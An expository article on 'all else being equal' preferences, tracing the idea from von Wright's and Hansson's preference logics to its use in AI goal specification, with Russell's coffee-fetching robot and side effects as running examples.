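# Goals and preferences "all else being equal" in AI: what they say and what they leave undefined

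## What it means to want something "all else being equal"

A ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") preference is a preference for one thing over another when nothing else differs between them. People leave this condition unstated in most everyday statements of taste. In 1996 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave an example about furniture, which *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) quotes at length. Hansson told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table is better than any square one. Georg Henrik von Wright built a logic on preferences of this kind in 1963, and around 1990 computer scientists began using them to explain what it means to give a program a goal.

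Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch some coffee. The instruction mentions only coffee, although the person presumably also cares about the vase in the hallway and the money in the kitchen drawer. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, used this request to ask how a robot could do anything useful while knowing so little about what people want. Russell's answer was that the instruction is evidence that coffee is worth more, all else being equal, than the robot would otherwise have assumed. Russell added that the robot's uncertainty about the value of everything else does not matter, provided the robot leaves everything else unchanged.

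"All else being equal" can mean two different things, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating them as one. On the comparative reading, the request "fetch coffee" means that an outcome with coffee is better than one without it when the two are otherwise the same. This ranks outcomes but forbids no action. On the preservation reading, the request means "bring about coffee and do not change the rest", which restricts what a robot may do.

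A robot that breaks the vase on its way back with the cup violates the preservation reading but not the comparative one. Coffee with a broken vase and no coffee with an intact vase differ in two respects, so a preference that covers only outcomes that differ only in coffee does not rank them. A robot that stops to mop up a spill also violates only the preservation reading, because it changes something the request did not mention, even if the person would be delighted.

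Getting from one reading to the other takes an extra premise about the world. Russell offered the premise that people have long acted on their preferences, so the world already roughly reflects what they want, and leaving it alone is usually good. An agent acts on that premise only if someone builds it in. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) write in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that agents that learn by maximising a numerical reward are indifferent to whatever the designer left out of the reward, so the designer must specify both what to do and "the much larger space of what not to do". Changes to things outside the goal are called side effects.

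### Outcomes and how to rank them

To make either reading precise, we need to define the outcomes being compared. An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, allow an outcome to be the state of the world after a plan is carried out, or the whole history of states over an agent's lifetime. They require the set of outcomes to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect. If the person cares about the vase, "coffee on the desk" is too coarse to be an outcome, because it is true whether or not the vase survives.

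An attribute is one way outcomes can differ, such as whether the window is open. Each attribute has a set of possible values, and an outcome assigns one value to each attribute. Three yes-or-no attributes (coffee on the desk, vase intact, window open) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, and twenty give more than a million. That is too many to ask a person to rank, so researchers look for short statements that each settle many comparisons.

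In this setting, a proposition is the set of outcomes in which some statement is true. "There is coffee on the desk" corresponds to four of the eight outcomes above. People mostly state preferences between propositions ("coffee is better than no coffee"), but a choice ultimately leads to a single outcome. Logicians call extending a ranking of outcomes to a ranking of sets of outcomes "lifting", and there is more than one way to do it.

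The preference ordering ranks single outcomes. A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B". Wellman and Doyle, like most decision theorists, assume that this relation has three properties. Every outcome is at least as good as itself. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The ordering is also complete, meaning that for any two outcomes A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. If both hold, the outcomes are equally good, and if only A ≽ B holds, A is strictly better. The ordering doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another.

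Completeness is an assumption about the person's full preferences. A machine receives only a handful of statements, which usually leave many pairs of outcomes unranked. These pairs are incomparable under the stated preferences, which is different from being equally good. The logician Sören Halldén, whose 1957 book opened the formal study of "better", distinguished two senses of "equally good", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025). In the negative sense, two things are equally good when neither is better than the other. In the positive sense, they are equally good only when everything better than one is also better than the other, and everything worse than one is also worse than the other. Incomparable things can be equally good in the negative sense without being equally good in the positive sense.

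Preferences stated "all else being equal" can leave two outcomes incomparable, which is different from making them equally good. Suppose a person has said only that, all else being equal, coffee is better than no coffee, an intact vase is better than a broken one, and an open window is better than a shut one. These preferences don't rank coffee with a broken vase against no coffee with an intact vase when the window is shut in both cases. If the two outcomes were equally good, opening the window in the coffee outcome would make it strictly better than the other. But nothing the person has said supports that conclusion, since they might value the vase far more than coffee and fresh air together. A robot could justifiably pick at random between equally good outcomes, but when outcomes are incomparable, it lacks information and has some reason to ask. A program that records both cases as "no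 preference" will treat breaking the vase as acceptable.

### Goals that only divide success from failure

Classical AI planning used a much simpler method, in which the designer describes a goal condition and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that makes it true. Every possible state either satisfies the goal or does not, which amounts to a score of, say, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the usual refinement, in which the designer also supplies a cost function and the system finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal state. The cost function helps to choose among successful plans, but it covers only the costs that somebody thought to include.

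Wellman and Doyle point out that a goal defined only by success or failure gives no basis for choosing between two plans that both succeed, and no guidance when no plan can succeed. If the coffee machine is out of order, a robot with the goal "coffee on the desk" has no reason to bring tea instead of standing idle, since both count as failure. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman similarly object that goals that express desirability in absolute terms cannot express partial satisfaction or a preference for one goal over another. Many planners of the period tried to address these problems with heuristic scoring functions, but Wellman and Doyle objected that such functions had no clear meaning against which a designer could check them.

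Their main illustration is the hungry monkey of the planning literature, whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has bananas still differ in how long it took to get them, how many and how good they are, whether the monkey slipped on a peel, and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Once outcomes include such details, many with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without. A monkey that considers only bananas will therefore often choose badly, but an analyst who judged success only by the goal would find nothing wrong with its behaviour as long as it got them.

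Wellman and Doyle find that even in chess, the most favourable case, the idea that only two results matter is an approximation. Games can end in draws, and a player may care more about the match or tournament than about a single game. Wellman and Doyle also note that a goal in a planning system both marks a state as desirable and commits the agent to pursuing it. Their account deals only with desirability, so it belongs with the comparative reading.

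### Why "every outcome with X is better" is too strong

The monkey's trouble comes from a natural but mistaken way of lifting, which takes a preference for having bananas to mean that every outcome with bananas is at least as good as every outcome without them. Doyle and Wellman (1994) show in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* that this interpretation fails as soon as a person has two independent preferences.

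In their example, a person prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long hours, and must compare a high-paying job with long hours to a low-paying job with short hours. Under the strong interpretation, the preference about pay means that every high-paying job is at least as good as every low-paying one, so the high-paying job is at least as good as the other. By the same reasoning, the preference about hours makes the low-paying job at least as good. Anyone who holds both preferences must therefore consider the two jobs equally good. If the person then says that they prefer the high-paying job despite its long hours, they contradict what they have already said.

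Doyle and Wellman prove that, no matter how many suitably independent preferences there are, the strong interpretation leaves only three grades of outcome: those that satisfy all of the preferences, those that satisfy none, and a middle grade in which everything is equally good. A job that meets nine of ten wishes therefore ranks equal to a job that meets one.

Another way of lifting is too permissive. It requires only that for each outcome without X there be some outcome with X that is at least as good, which is true whenever the best outcome includes X. A person whose ideal morning includes coffee would meet this condition even if coffee made every other morning worse.

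"All else being equal" limits a preference to pairs of outcomes that are the same in other respects. A preference for high pay, all else being equal, ranks a high-paying job above a low-paying one only if the jobs are otherwise the same. If a person also prefers short hours, all else being equal, there are four kinds of job and six pairs to compare. The two preferences directly rank four pairs, because high pay beats low pay when the hours are the same, and short hours beat long hours when the pay is the same. By transitivity, high pay with short hours also beats low pay with long hours. The sixth pair, high pay with long hours and low pay with short hours, remains unranked, and the person can later rank it either way without contradiction.

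Boutilier and colleagues stress that preferences stated "all else being equal" are enough to identify the best combination when it is available, but do not settle which preference the person should sacrifice when it is not. Wellman and Doyle warn that achieving a goal need not leave the agent better off in expectation, because the goal may bring other things with it. This matters for any machine acting on such a preference, because the preference is about outcomes that differ in only one attribute, while actions seldom change just one. A robot that goes to a café for coffee, for example, also spends money and is away for twenty minutes.

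### When one attribute can be judged on its own

A general statement such as "high pay is better, all else being equal" also presupposes something about the person's preferences. It must hold at every level of the other attributes. Decision theorists call this condition preferential independence: the ranking of one attribute's values stays the same whatever values the other attributes take. In the notation of Boutilier and colleagues, let x₁ and x₂ be two values of the attribute in question, and y₁ and y₂ any two settings of all the others. The attribute is preferentially independent when

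x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂.

Changing the background from y₁ to y₂ must not change which value of the attribute a person prefers. Where this condition holds, we need to ask the person about the attribute only once, and the answer applies to every background.

In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so the preference between wines is not independent of the soup. "White is better than red, all else being equal" is then false as a general statement, and so is its opposite, although the diner has a definite preference once the soup is chosen. Independence requires only that the direction of a preference stay the same, so its strength can vary. Someone may care a great deal about pay when the hours are long and only slightly when they are short, and the condition still holds as long as higher pay never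 becomes the worse option.

### What "all else" contains

All of these definitions assume a settled list of the other respects in which outcomes can differ. In ordinary speech, that list is loose. Hansson's remark about the tables, for example, names a few characteristics, ends in "etc.", and requires only that the tables not differ "significantly". A listener who knows about furniture and living rooms can fill in the rest, but a program needs some source for that information.

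The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the interpretation of "all else being equal" the core problem of the subject, and illustrates it with a man who prefers red wine to white, but not when the red is poisoned and the white is not. The same stated preference can rank the wines differently depending on which attributes are listed for comparison. If the list includes whether a wine is poisoned, the preference ranks safe red above safe white and correctly leaves poisoned red and safe white unranked. If the list contains only colour and price, a poisoned red and a safe white at the same price differ only in colour among the listed attributes, so the preference ranks the poisoned red higher.

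Wellman and Doyle's requirement that outcomes distinguish everything the agent cares about rules out the shorter list. But to apply the requirement, someone must already know what the man cares about, including things too obvious for him to mention. Including everything isn't safe either, because if an outcome is a full history of the world down to the last detail, no two outcomes that a robot could bring about will differ in coffee alone. The comparative reading would then rank none of the robot's options directly, and the preservation reading would forbid every way of fetching the cup. A usable "all else" has to leave something out, and both readings depend on what is left out and who decides, which could be the person making the request, the designer who wrote the list of attributes, or the machine.

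## Von Wright's logic of preference

In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave one of the earliest exact definitions of "all else". He started from a fixed set of elementary propositions, such as "I have my raincoat" and "I have my boots". "All else" is then every proposition in the set that does not appear in the preference.

In his 1957 book *On the Logic of "Better"*, Halldén added symbols for "better than" and "equally good" to propositional logic and asked which formulas containing them hold no matter what is being compared. One of the debatable results is contraposition, the rule that if p is better than q, then not-q is better than not-p. By this rule, someone who would rather own a car than a motorbike would also rather lack a motorbike than lack a car. Von Wright adopted several of Halldén's principles and added the one that expresses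 "all else being equal".

Below, p > q means that a person prefers p to q, where p and q are states of affairs that either hold or do not. The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "exactly when". Von Wright excluded preferences about preferences and considered only intrinsic preferences, which people hold as a matter of taste rather than for some further reason.

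### The five principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five principles. Asymmetry rules out opposite preferences:

(p > q) → ¬(q > p)

Someone who prefers tea to coffee does not also prefer coffee to tea. Transitivity links preferences into chains:

(p > q) ∧ (q > r) → (p > r)

If the same person prefers coffee to cocoa, they prefer tea to cocoa.

Conjunctive expansion spells out what a person compares when two states could both hold, or both fail to hold:

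(p > q) ↔ (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q)

For von Wright, preferring a cat to a dog means preferring a cat and no dog to a dog and no cat. He supported this by thinking of preferences as attitudes to change. Whichever animals a person starts with, if any, the alternatives are a cat without a dog and a dog without a cat. A cat-lover who has both would rather lose the dog than the cat. One who has only a cat would rather keep it than swap it for a dog, and one who has only a dog would welcome swapping it for a cat. One who has neither would rather get only a cat than only a dog.

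Distribution breaks up preferences that contain "or":

p > (q ∨ r) ↔ (p > q) ∧ (p > r)

A similar rule covers preferences involving "or". *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers flying to taking either a bus or a train, and who therefore prefers flying to taking a bus and flying to taking a train. Von Wright's own formula handles "or" on both sides at once and builds in expansion, so a preference for "p or q" over "r or s" becomes four separate comparisons.

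The last principle, amplification, is von Wright's version of "all else being equal":

(p > q) ↔ ((p ∧ r) > (q ∧ r)) ∧ ((p ∧ ¬r) > (q ∧ ¬r))

Here r is any letter that occurs in neither p nor q. For example, a person prefers a cat to a dog if and only if they prefer the cat both when they have a garden and when they don't. Von Wright called preferences that meet this test unconditional. Someone who prefers a cat only when they have no garden does not have a preference for cats in his sense.

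### The raincoat, the umbrella and the boots

Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate amplification with a person who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella and who may or may not have boots. By expansion, the person prefers having the raincoat without the umbrella to having the umbrella without the raincoat. The preference does not mention boots, so amplification turns it into two comparisons, one with boots on both sides and one without boots on either side:

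(raincoat ∧ ¬umbrella ∧ boots) > (¬raincoat ∧ umbrella ∧ boots)

(raincoat ∧ ¬umbrella ∧ ¬boots) > (¬raincoat ∧ umbrella ∧ ¬boots)

The eight possible outcomes form 28 pairs, and the preference directly ranks only these two. It does not rank a raincoat without boots against an umbrella with boots. The person may well prefer the umbrella with boots because losing the boots matters more to them than losing the raincoat, and this would not contradict their preference for the raincoat. The preference also does not rank a raincoat with boots against an umbrella without boots, since the person has not said that boots are good.

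If we add a hat to the list of propositions, each of the two comparisons splits again, into one with the hat on both sides and one with it on neither. With n unmentioned propositions there are 2ⁿ comparisons, and the two outcomes in each differ only in the raincoat and the umbrella.

Amplification holds constant propositions from what von Wright called the universe of discourse, the set of elementary propositions under discussion. What counts as "the rest" therefore depends on the vocabulary, as the ranking of the poisoned wine did. If the vocabulary lacks "boots", the preference for a raincoat over an umbrella ranks a raincoat without boots above an umbrella with boots. Once "boots" is added, the preference no longer ranks the two. Wellman and Doyle later found the same dependence in the goals of planning programs.

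### Checking whether one preference follows from others

Von Wright presented the logic as a procedure for testing formulas, not as a set of axioms from which to derive theorems. The procedure uses expansion, distribution and amplification to rewrite each preference as comparisons between complete descriptions. It then uses asymmetry and transitivity to check whether the formula could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to this formula:

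(p > ¬p) ∧ (¬q > q) → (p > q)

Let p be "there is coffee on the desk" and q be "someone is drilling outside". The formula then means that a person who prefers coffee to no coffee, and quiet to drilling, also prefers coffee to drilling.

Expansion turns the conclusion p > q into (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q), which means preferring coffee in quiet to drilling without coffee. It leaves the premises unchanged, because having coffee already excludes not having it. The formula has no "or" inside its comparisons, so distribution does not change it.

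Amplification then applies to the premises. The preference for coffee does not mention drilling, so it becomes two comparisons:

(p ∧ q) > (¬p ∧ q) and (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ ¬q)

The preference for quiet does not mention coffee, so it also becomes two:

(p ∧ ¬q) > (p ∧ q) and (¬p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q)

The conclusion already mentions both letters, so it stays as it is. For the formula to be false, all four of these comparisons would have to hold while the conclusion failed. But if they hold, coffee in quiet is preferred to quiet without coffee, which is preferred to drilling without coffee. By transitivity, coffee in quiet is preferred to drilling without coffee, which is the conclusion, so the formula is a logical truth.

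If we change the second premise to q > ¬q, so that the person wants both p and q, the formula is no longer a logical truth. The premises then don't rank p without q against q without p, just as the preferences about pay and hours didn't rank one pair of jobs.

### Why amplification applies only to letters

In most logics, a formula that holds for every proposition r still holds when we replace r with something more complicated, such as "s or t". Halldén's Theory A has a rule that allows this. Amplification is incompatible with such a rule, because a more complicated replacement contains more letters and so changes what counts as "the rest".

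Suppose the vocabulary is raincoat, umbrella, boots and hat, and we replace r with "boots or hat". The part of amplification in which r is true then becomes:

(raincoat ∧ (boots ∨ hat)) > (umbrella ∧ (boots ∨ hat))

This formula mentions all four letters, so nothing remains to hold constant. It would rank a raincoat with only a hat above an umbrella with only boots. The original preference for the raincoat did not rank those two outcomes, because they also differ in boots and hat.

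Another replacement makes all preference impossible. Let r be "I have neither a raincoat nor an umbrella". Amplification then implies that anyone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella also prefers "I have a raincoat, and I have neither" to "I have an umbrella, and I have neither". Both are contradictions, so they are logically equivalent. If logically equivalent descriptions count as the same state, the person prefers a state to itself, which asymmetry forbids. The same argument rules out a preference between any p and q.

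Amplification is safe when r stands for an elementary state that can hold or fail independently of the others. The logic therefore can't be applied without a list of such states, and it provides no way to produce one.

### The revision of 1972

Von Wright returned to the subject in *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972), where he described preferences in terms of possible worlds, each of which makes every proposition under consideration either true or false. He called a preference between two states holistic when it holds "all else being equal", meaning that if two worlds differ only in those two states, the world with the preferred state is preferred.

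The new account also changed where the list of propositions comes from. *Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2022) explains that, for von Wright, the worlds need only cover a person's "preference horizon" at a given time, which consists of the states the person takes into account as surrounding circumstances. This makes the list manageable and ties it to the person whose preferences are in question, but it also excludes anything the person is not thinking about from "the rest". If it never occurs to a man that wine might be poisoned, his preference for red wine does not hold poison constant.

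Von Wright's 1972 paper gave two definitions of preferring s to t in given circumstances, both set out in Cvetković's *The Logic of Preference and Decision Supporting Systems* (1994). The stricter definition requires every world with s and not t to be better than every world with t and not s. The weaker one requires only that some world of the first kind be better than some world of the second, and that none of the second be better than any of the first. Someone who likes a raincoat better than a hat, and an umbrella exactly as much as a hat, prefers "a raincoat or an umbrella" to a hat under the weaker definition but not the stricter one. Von Wright found both definitions reasonable and wrote that there was "nothing to decide between them on grounds of logic".

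Von Wright also replaced transitivity with a stronger principle, comparability:

(p > q) → (p > r) ∨ (r > q)

By comparability, if p is better than q, then any third thing r is either worse than p or better than q. Together with asymmetry, this implies transitivity. Suppose p > q and q > r. Then comparability gives either p > r or r > q. Asymmetry rules out r > q because q > r, so p > r.

Cvetković points out that comparability also makes a single relation of indifference enough, whereas the 1963 system needed two. In that system, the diner whose choice of wine depends on the soup has no preference between white and red, and so is "indifferent" in a weak sense. But the diner prefers one of them at any actual meal, so von Wright defined a stronger relation, value-equality, for cases in which neither option is better in any circumstances.

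Comparability is plausible for whole worlds, but it can fail for holistic preferences between single states. Someone might always prefer a raincoat to an umbrella, but prefer boots to either on muddy ground and either to boots on dry pavement. This person prefers neither the raincoat to boots nor boots to the umbrella in all circumstances, so comparability fails. Von Wright held that holistic preferences are asymmetric and transitive but do not rank all states in a single order from best to worst, and he blamed much of the confusion in the field on failure to notice this.

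### Objections to expansion

Von Wright remarked in 1972 that writers on preference disagreed about nearly all of its basic laws. Conjunctive expansion drew some of the sharpest criticism. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa, whose 1966 argument Cvetković quotes, judged a state by the pleasure or displeasure it entails. They compared "there are not three happy Greeks" with "there are two unhappy Romans". The first entails neither pleasure nor displeasure and the second entails displeasure, so the first is better. Conjunctive expansion then implies that a world with neither the happy Greeks nor the unhappy Romans is better than a world with both, but Chisholm and Sosa thought it was worse.

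Von Wright replied only that such criticisms had "failed to convince me", but the 1972 account suggests a better answer. Chisholm and Sosa gave each state a value of its own, based on what it entails in isolation. Von Wright compared states as parts of whole situations, in which the happy Greeks and the unhappy Romans are each either present or absent. On that view, the absence of three happy Greeks has no value of its own to weigh against the two unhappy Romans, so the example refutes expansion only for someone who already accepts that states have values in isolation.

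A different problem arises when one state entails the other. Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, give the example of preferring "I work hard and earn a lot of money" to "I work hard". Expansion turns the first state into working hard and earning a lot while not working hard, which is impossible, and the second into working hard without earning a lot. In 1989 Sven Ove Hansson, who gave the example of the tables, proposed removing the other state from each side only when this leaves something possible, and otherwise keeping the side as it was. The comparison is then between working hard for a lot of money and working hard without it, which is surely what the speaker meant.

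Jennings criticised expansion at length in *Preference and choice as logical correlates* (1967) and, according to van Benthem and colleagues, concluded that it is a principle of choice, not of preference. The distinction makes sense, since choosing between two things usually means taking one and giving up the other, while someone can prefer one state to another without supposing that they exclude each other.

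Van Benthem and colleagues accept only half of the principle. In their logic, a preference for p over q implies the expanded preference, but the expanded preference does not always imply the original. Suppose a raincoat and an umbrella come only as a set. No outcome contains just one of them, so the expanded preference has nothing to compare and holds trivially. The original preference fails, because it would require the outcome with both to be better than itself.

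Doyle and Wellman nevertheless built expansion into their definition of preference. They argued that two outcomes that both contain a raincoat can differ only in whether they also contain an umbrella, so comparing them doesn't show whether a raincoat is preferred to an umbrella.

### Objections to distribution

In *Fundamental axioms for preference relations* (1968), Bengt Hansson derived consequences from several versions of the principle that preference distributes over "or", and found them too peculiar to accept. Hansson concluded that the principle holds "only in very restricted contexts (if ever)".

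The rain gear example shows how distribution can go wrong. "I have a raincoat" is logically equivalent to "I have a raincoat and boots, or a raincoat and no boots", and "I have an umbrella" can be expanded in the same way. If we put these longer versions into the preference for a raincoat over an umbrella and apply distribution, one result is a preference for a raincoat without boots over an umbrella with boots. Amplification was supposed to prevent this conclusion, but it holds constant only what a preference doesn't mention, and the longer versions mention boots.

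Van Benthem and colleagues defend distribution, which holds in their logic as long as the list of things to hold constant stays the same throughout the argument. If boots are on the list, the unwanted preference is harmless because it would apply only to outcomes that both include boots or both lack them. It would not apply to a choice between a raincoat without boots and an umbrella with boots.

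Transitivity needs a similar precaution, because the list of things held constant can change from one comparison to the next. Comparing a raincoat with an umbrella holds hats constant, while comparing an umbrella with a hat holds raincoats constant. Van Benthem and colleagues construct a case in which this change makes p > r fail even though p > q and q > r hold. Doyle and colleagues prove that transitivity holds for single letters when every combination of them is possible, and show that it can fail for compound statements.

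### "The rest" as a matter of wording

These difficulties with substitution and distribution arise because "the rest" in von Wright's 1963 logic depends on which letters appear in a sentence, so two sentences with the same meaning can hold different things constant. Doyle and Wellman complained that von Wright neither uncovered nor dealt with the problems of defining "all else" by a sentence's wording. As a result, they said, the logic supports only the simplest inferences, more or less those von Wright demonstrated.

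Doyle and colleagues had already proposed a partial remedy in 1991. They held constant every letter that doesn't affect whether the compared statements are true, even if it appears in them. "I have a raincoat, and I either have boots or do not" mentions boots, but its truth depends only on the raincoat, so whether I have boots is held constant. Under this rule, statements with the same meaning always have the same "rest".

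They also proved the two halves of amplification separately, under different conditions. If a person prefers p to q both when r is true and when it is false, the person prefers p to q overall, provided that r depends on none of the letters on which p and q depend. Inferring a preference in a particular circumstance from the overall preference also requires that p and q depend on different letters from each other, and that the circumstance be a plain list of facts, such as "boots and no hat". "Boots or hat" does not qualify, for the same reason that it was a bad substitute for r.

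With this remedy, "the rest" no longer depends on how a person words a preference, but it still depends on the vocabulary in which they state it. A rule about letters cannot hold boots constant if the vocabulary has no letter for boots.

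## Competing readings of "other things being equal"

Von Wright used the wording of a preference to determine what to hold constant. Other writers have proposed comparing outcomes that are similar enough, outcomes that agree on an explicit list of points, or outcomes in which everything else is normal. For the same drinker, "Red wine is better than white, other things being equal" can be true on one of these readings and false on another.

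### Comparing similar outcomes

Hansson (2001), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, explained that the remark about tables, which applied only if they did not differ "significantly", concerned only the couple's own living room. Hansson (1996), in *What is ceteris paribus preference?*, had already given a logic for such remarks, which derives general preferences, such as "round is better than square", from a ranking of complete alternatives.

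The alternatives are smaller than possible worlds. There are at least two of them, each is a consistent set of sentences, and they all settle the same questions. If one includes "the table is oak", each of the others must include either that sentence or its negation, but none of them needs to include anything about the weather in Lisbon. Hansson called such alternatives contextually complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives a reason for preferring them: nobody can deliberate about a fully specified world, so the alternatives should cover only what a person is considering.

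Small alternatives also keep far-fetched cases from refuting a preference. In some possible worlds, the living room is so narrow that only a square table fits. If two such worlds differ only in the shape of the table, the one with the square table is better, which would refute a preference for round tables that had to hold in every world. This case doesn't arise when the alternatives describe only tables for the actual room.

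To work out what "p is better than q" compares, Hansson next used von Wright's expansion, which compares p without q to q without p. He also used the earlier repair, which leaves a side unchanged if removing the other state would make that side impossible. What counts as impossible now depends on the alternatives available.

The meaning of a preference can depend on which options are available. Suppose a table buyer says that having a drawer is better than being oak. In a shop that sells some pine tables with drawers, this compares tables that have a drawer but aren't oak with oak tables that have no drawer. In a shop where every table with a drawer is oak, it compares oak tables with a drawer to oak tables without one.

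Contraposition also fails in the shop where only oak tables have drawers. By that rule, if a drawer is better than oak, then not being oak is better than having no drawer. But the second preference compares tables of other woods with oak tables that have no drawer. A buyer who likes both drawers and oak will accept the first preference and reject the second.

Usually many pairs of alternatives fit the two sides of a preference, and not all of them are relevant. *What is ceteris paribus preference?* handles this with a representation function, f, which selects the pairs to compare:

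p ≽ q if and only if A ≽ B for every pair (A, B) that f selects for p and q.

Suppose a shop has eight tables, one for each combination of round or square, oak or pine, and cheap or expensive. There are 16 ways to pair a round table with a square one. If f selects all 16 pairs, "round is at least as good as square" means that every round table is at least as good as every square one, the reading that Doyle and Wellman showed to be too strong. If f selects only the four pairs that match in wood and price, we get the comparative reading. f can also select a set of pairs between these two.

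Exact matches are often missing. Suppose the shop has only a round oak table at €400, a square oak table at €410 and a square pine table at €400. A function that requires exact matches selects no pairs, so "round is at least as good as square" and "square is at least as good as round" both hold trivially. Hansson suggested basing the function on similarity, so that it selects the closest pairs available. The round table should presumably be compared with the square oak one, because €10 matters less than the difference between oak and pine.

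Counting differences doesn't explain why €10 matters less. Each square table differs from the round one in one respect besides shape, so the count is a tie. The count also depends on how we describe the tables. If the catalogue lists the colour and the hardness of the wood separately, the pine table differs in two respects. The obvious alternative is that a difference is significant if the buyer cares about it. But then a listener must already know roughly how much the buyer cares about wood and price to understand the remark about shape. The logic doesn't provide this information, because it takes the similarity relation as an input.

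Similarity also does not carry over from one comparison to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but the first is clearly better than the last. In the same way, a chain of tables can run from €400 to €4,000 without a significant difference between neighbours.

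### Writing the list into the formula

Van Benthem and colleagues replaced similarity with agreement on a list of items. If outcome A agrees with B on every item, and B with C, then A agrees with C, which is not always true of similarity. The list therefore divides outcomes into groups, and the logic uses only comparisons within a group.

They call the list Γ (gamma). It is a set of formulas, and it appears inside the operators of the logic. Two states w and v agree on Γ, written w ≡Γ v, when every formula in Γ has the same truth value in both. The central operator has this truth condition:

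⟨Γ⟩≤φ is true at w if and only if there is a state v such that v ≽ w, w ≡Γ v, and φ is true at v.

In words, φ is true in some state that is at least as good as this one and matches it on everything in Γ. A second operator, ⟨Γ⟩<, requires that state to be strictly better. A third ignores the ranking and requires only that the two states match on everything in Γ.

Suppose a person has an intact vase but no coffee, and would gladly give up the vase for coffee. The only other possible state has coffee and a broken vase. If Γ is empty, "there is a better state with coffee" is true. If Γ contains "the vase is intact", the statement is false, because the vase is broken in the only state with coffee.

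A general preference for p over q then means that no state with q is at least as good as a state with p that agrees with it on Γ. This definition assumes that the ranking of states is complete. Von Wright's version is the special case in which Γ contains every letter that p and q do not mention, and amplification then follows as a theorem.

As Γ grows, there are fewer pairs to compare. The shop with eight tables shows the effect on "round is better than square":

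| Formulas in Γ | Pairs to compare | What the preference requires |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | Every round table is better than every square one |
| "oak" | 8 | Round is better among tables of the same wood |
| "oak", "cheap" | 4 | Round is better among tables of the same wood and price |
| "oak", "cheap", "round" | 0 | Nothing |

A general preference that holds for one list therefore also holds for any longer list. The reverse is true of the operator ⟨Γ⟩≤, which requires a matching state, because a longer list makes one harder to find. By an axiom of the logic, if Γ′ contains everything in Γ, then ⟨Γ′⟩≤φ implies ⟨Γ⟩≤φ. The last row of the table shows what happens if the list is too long. A round table and a square one always differ on "round", so the preference for round tables and the preference for square tables both hold trivially. Lengthening the list makes a preference easier to accept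 but less informative.

Other axioms specify when a formula can safely be added to Γ. Suppose I have boots now, and some state that is at least as good as the current one and matches it on Γ has both a raincoat and boots. That state still qualifies after "boots" is added to Γ, because I have boots in both.

Because Γ is written down, it can stay the same throughout an argument. This avoids the problems with distribution and transitivity that arise when the list depends on wording.

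Γ can contain compound formulas as well as letters. A list could include "the table costs between €400 and €450", which gives a rough version of Hansson's "significantly". Because this range has exact limits, a €449 table matches one at €401 but not one at €451.

In some problems, the right list is obvious. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Van Benthem and colleagues express this by putting the other players' strategies in Γ and requiring that no matching state be strictly better for the player in question. The definition of the game supplies this list, but a request for coffee has no such definition. The logic doesn't determine which Γ to use. It only gives the consequences of a chosen Γ, even one that omits the vase.

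### Finite and infinite lists

When Γ is finite, we can translate the new operators into ordinary preference logic, which has operators for "some state at least as good" and "some strictly better state" but no lists. Writing ◇≤ for the first of these, and taking Γ to contain only "boots", the translation of ⟨Γ⟩≤φ is:

(boots ∧ ◇≤(boots ∧ φ)) ∨ (¬boots ∧ ◇≤(¬boots ∧ φ))

Either I have boots, and some state at least as good has boots and φ, or I have no boots, and some state at least as good has φ but no boots. With n formulas in Γ, the translation has up to 2ⁿ parts, one for each combination of truth values. Ordinary preference logic can therefore express anything a finite list can, although the translation soon becomes too long to be practical. Van Benthem and colleagues also give a complete set of axioms for finite lists, so every valid formula can be proved using the lists directly.

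Infinite lists can express more than finite ones. For example, holding a temperature exactly constant may take infinitely many formulas, one for each threshold it could be above or below. The translation would then need infinitely long formulas, which ordinary preference logic doesn't allow.

Van Benthem and colleagues show that some statements with infinite lists can be true only if there are infinitely many states. Let the list Γ contain "one improvement is possible", "two successive improvements are possible", and so on for every number. Suppose some state v is strictly better than the present state w and agrees with it on the whole list. One improvement is possible from w, the move to v, so by agreement one is also possible from v. Two are therefore possible from w, so two are possible from v, and so on. Since there is no limit to the number of successive improvements, there must be infinitely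 many states.

In 2011 Seligman and Girard axiomatised part of the logic of infinite lists, the validities they called "flexible". They also proposed an alternative semantics in which every validity is flexible, so their axioms cover all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2025 entry on preference logic, axiomatising the original logic for arbitrary infinite lists was still an open problem.

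### All else being normal

Many people who say they prefer red wine to white would still choose white with fish. This is an exception to their preference and doesn't make it false. On the equality reading, however, the preference is false if the meal is one of the things held equal, because red would have to be better with fish as well as with meat. On the normality reading, "other things being equal" means "under normal conditions", so the preference can be true. If fish is the exceptional case, the preference concerns only meals without it.

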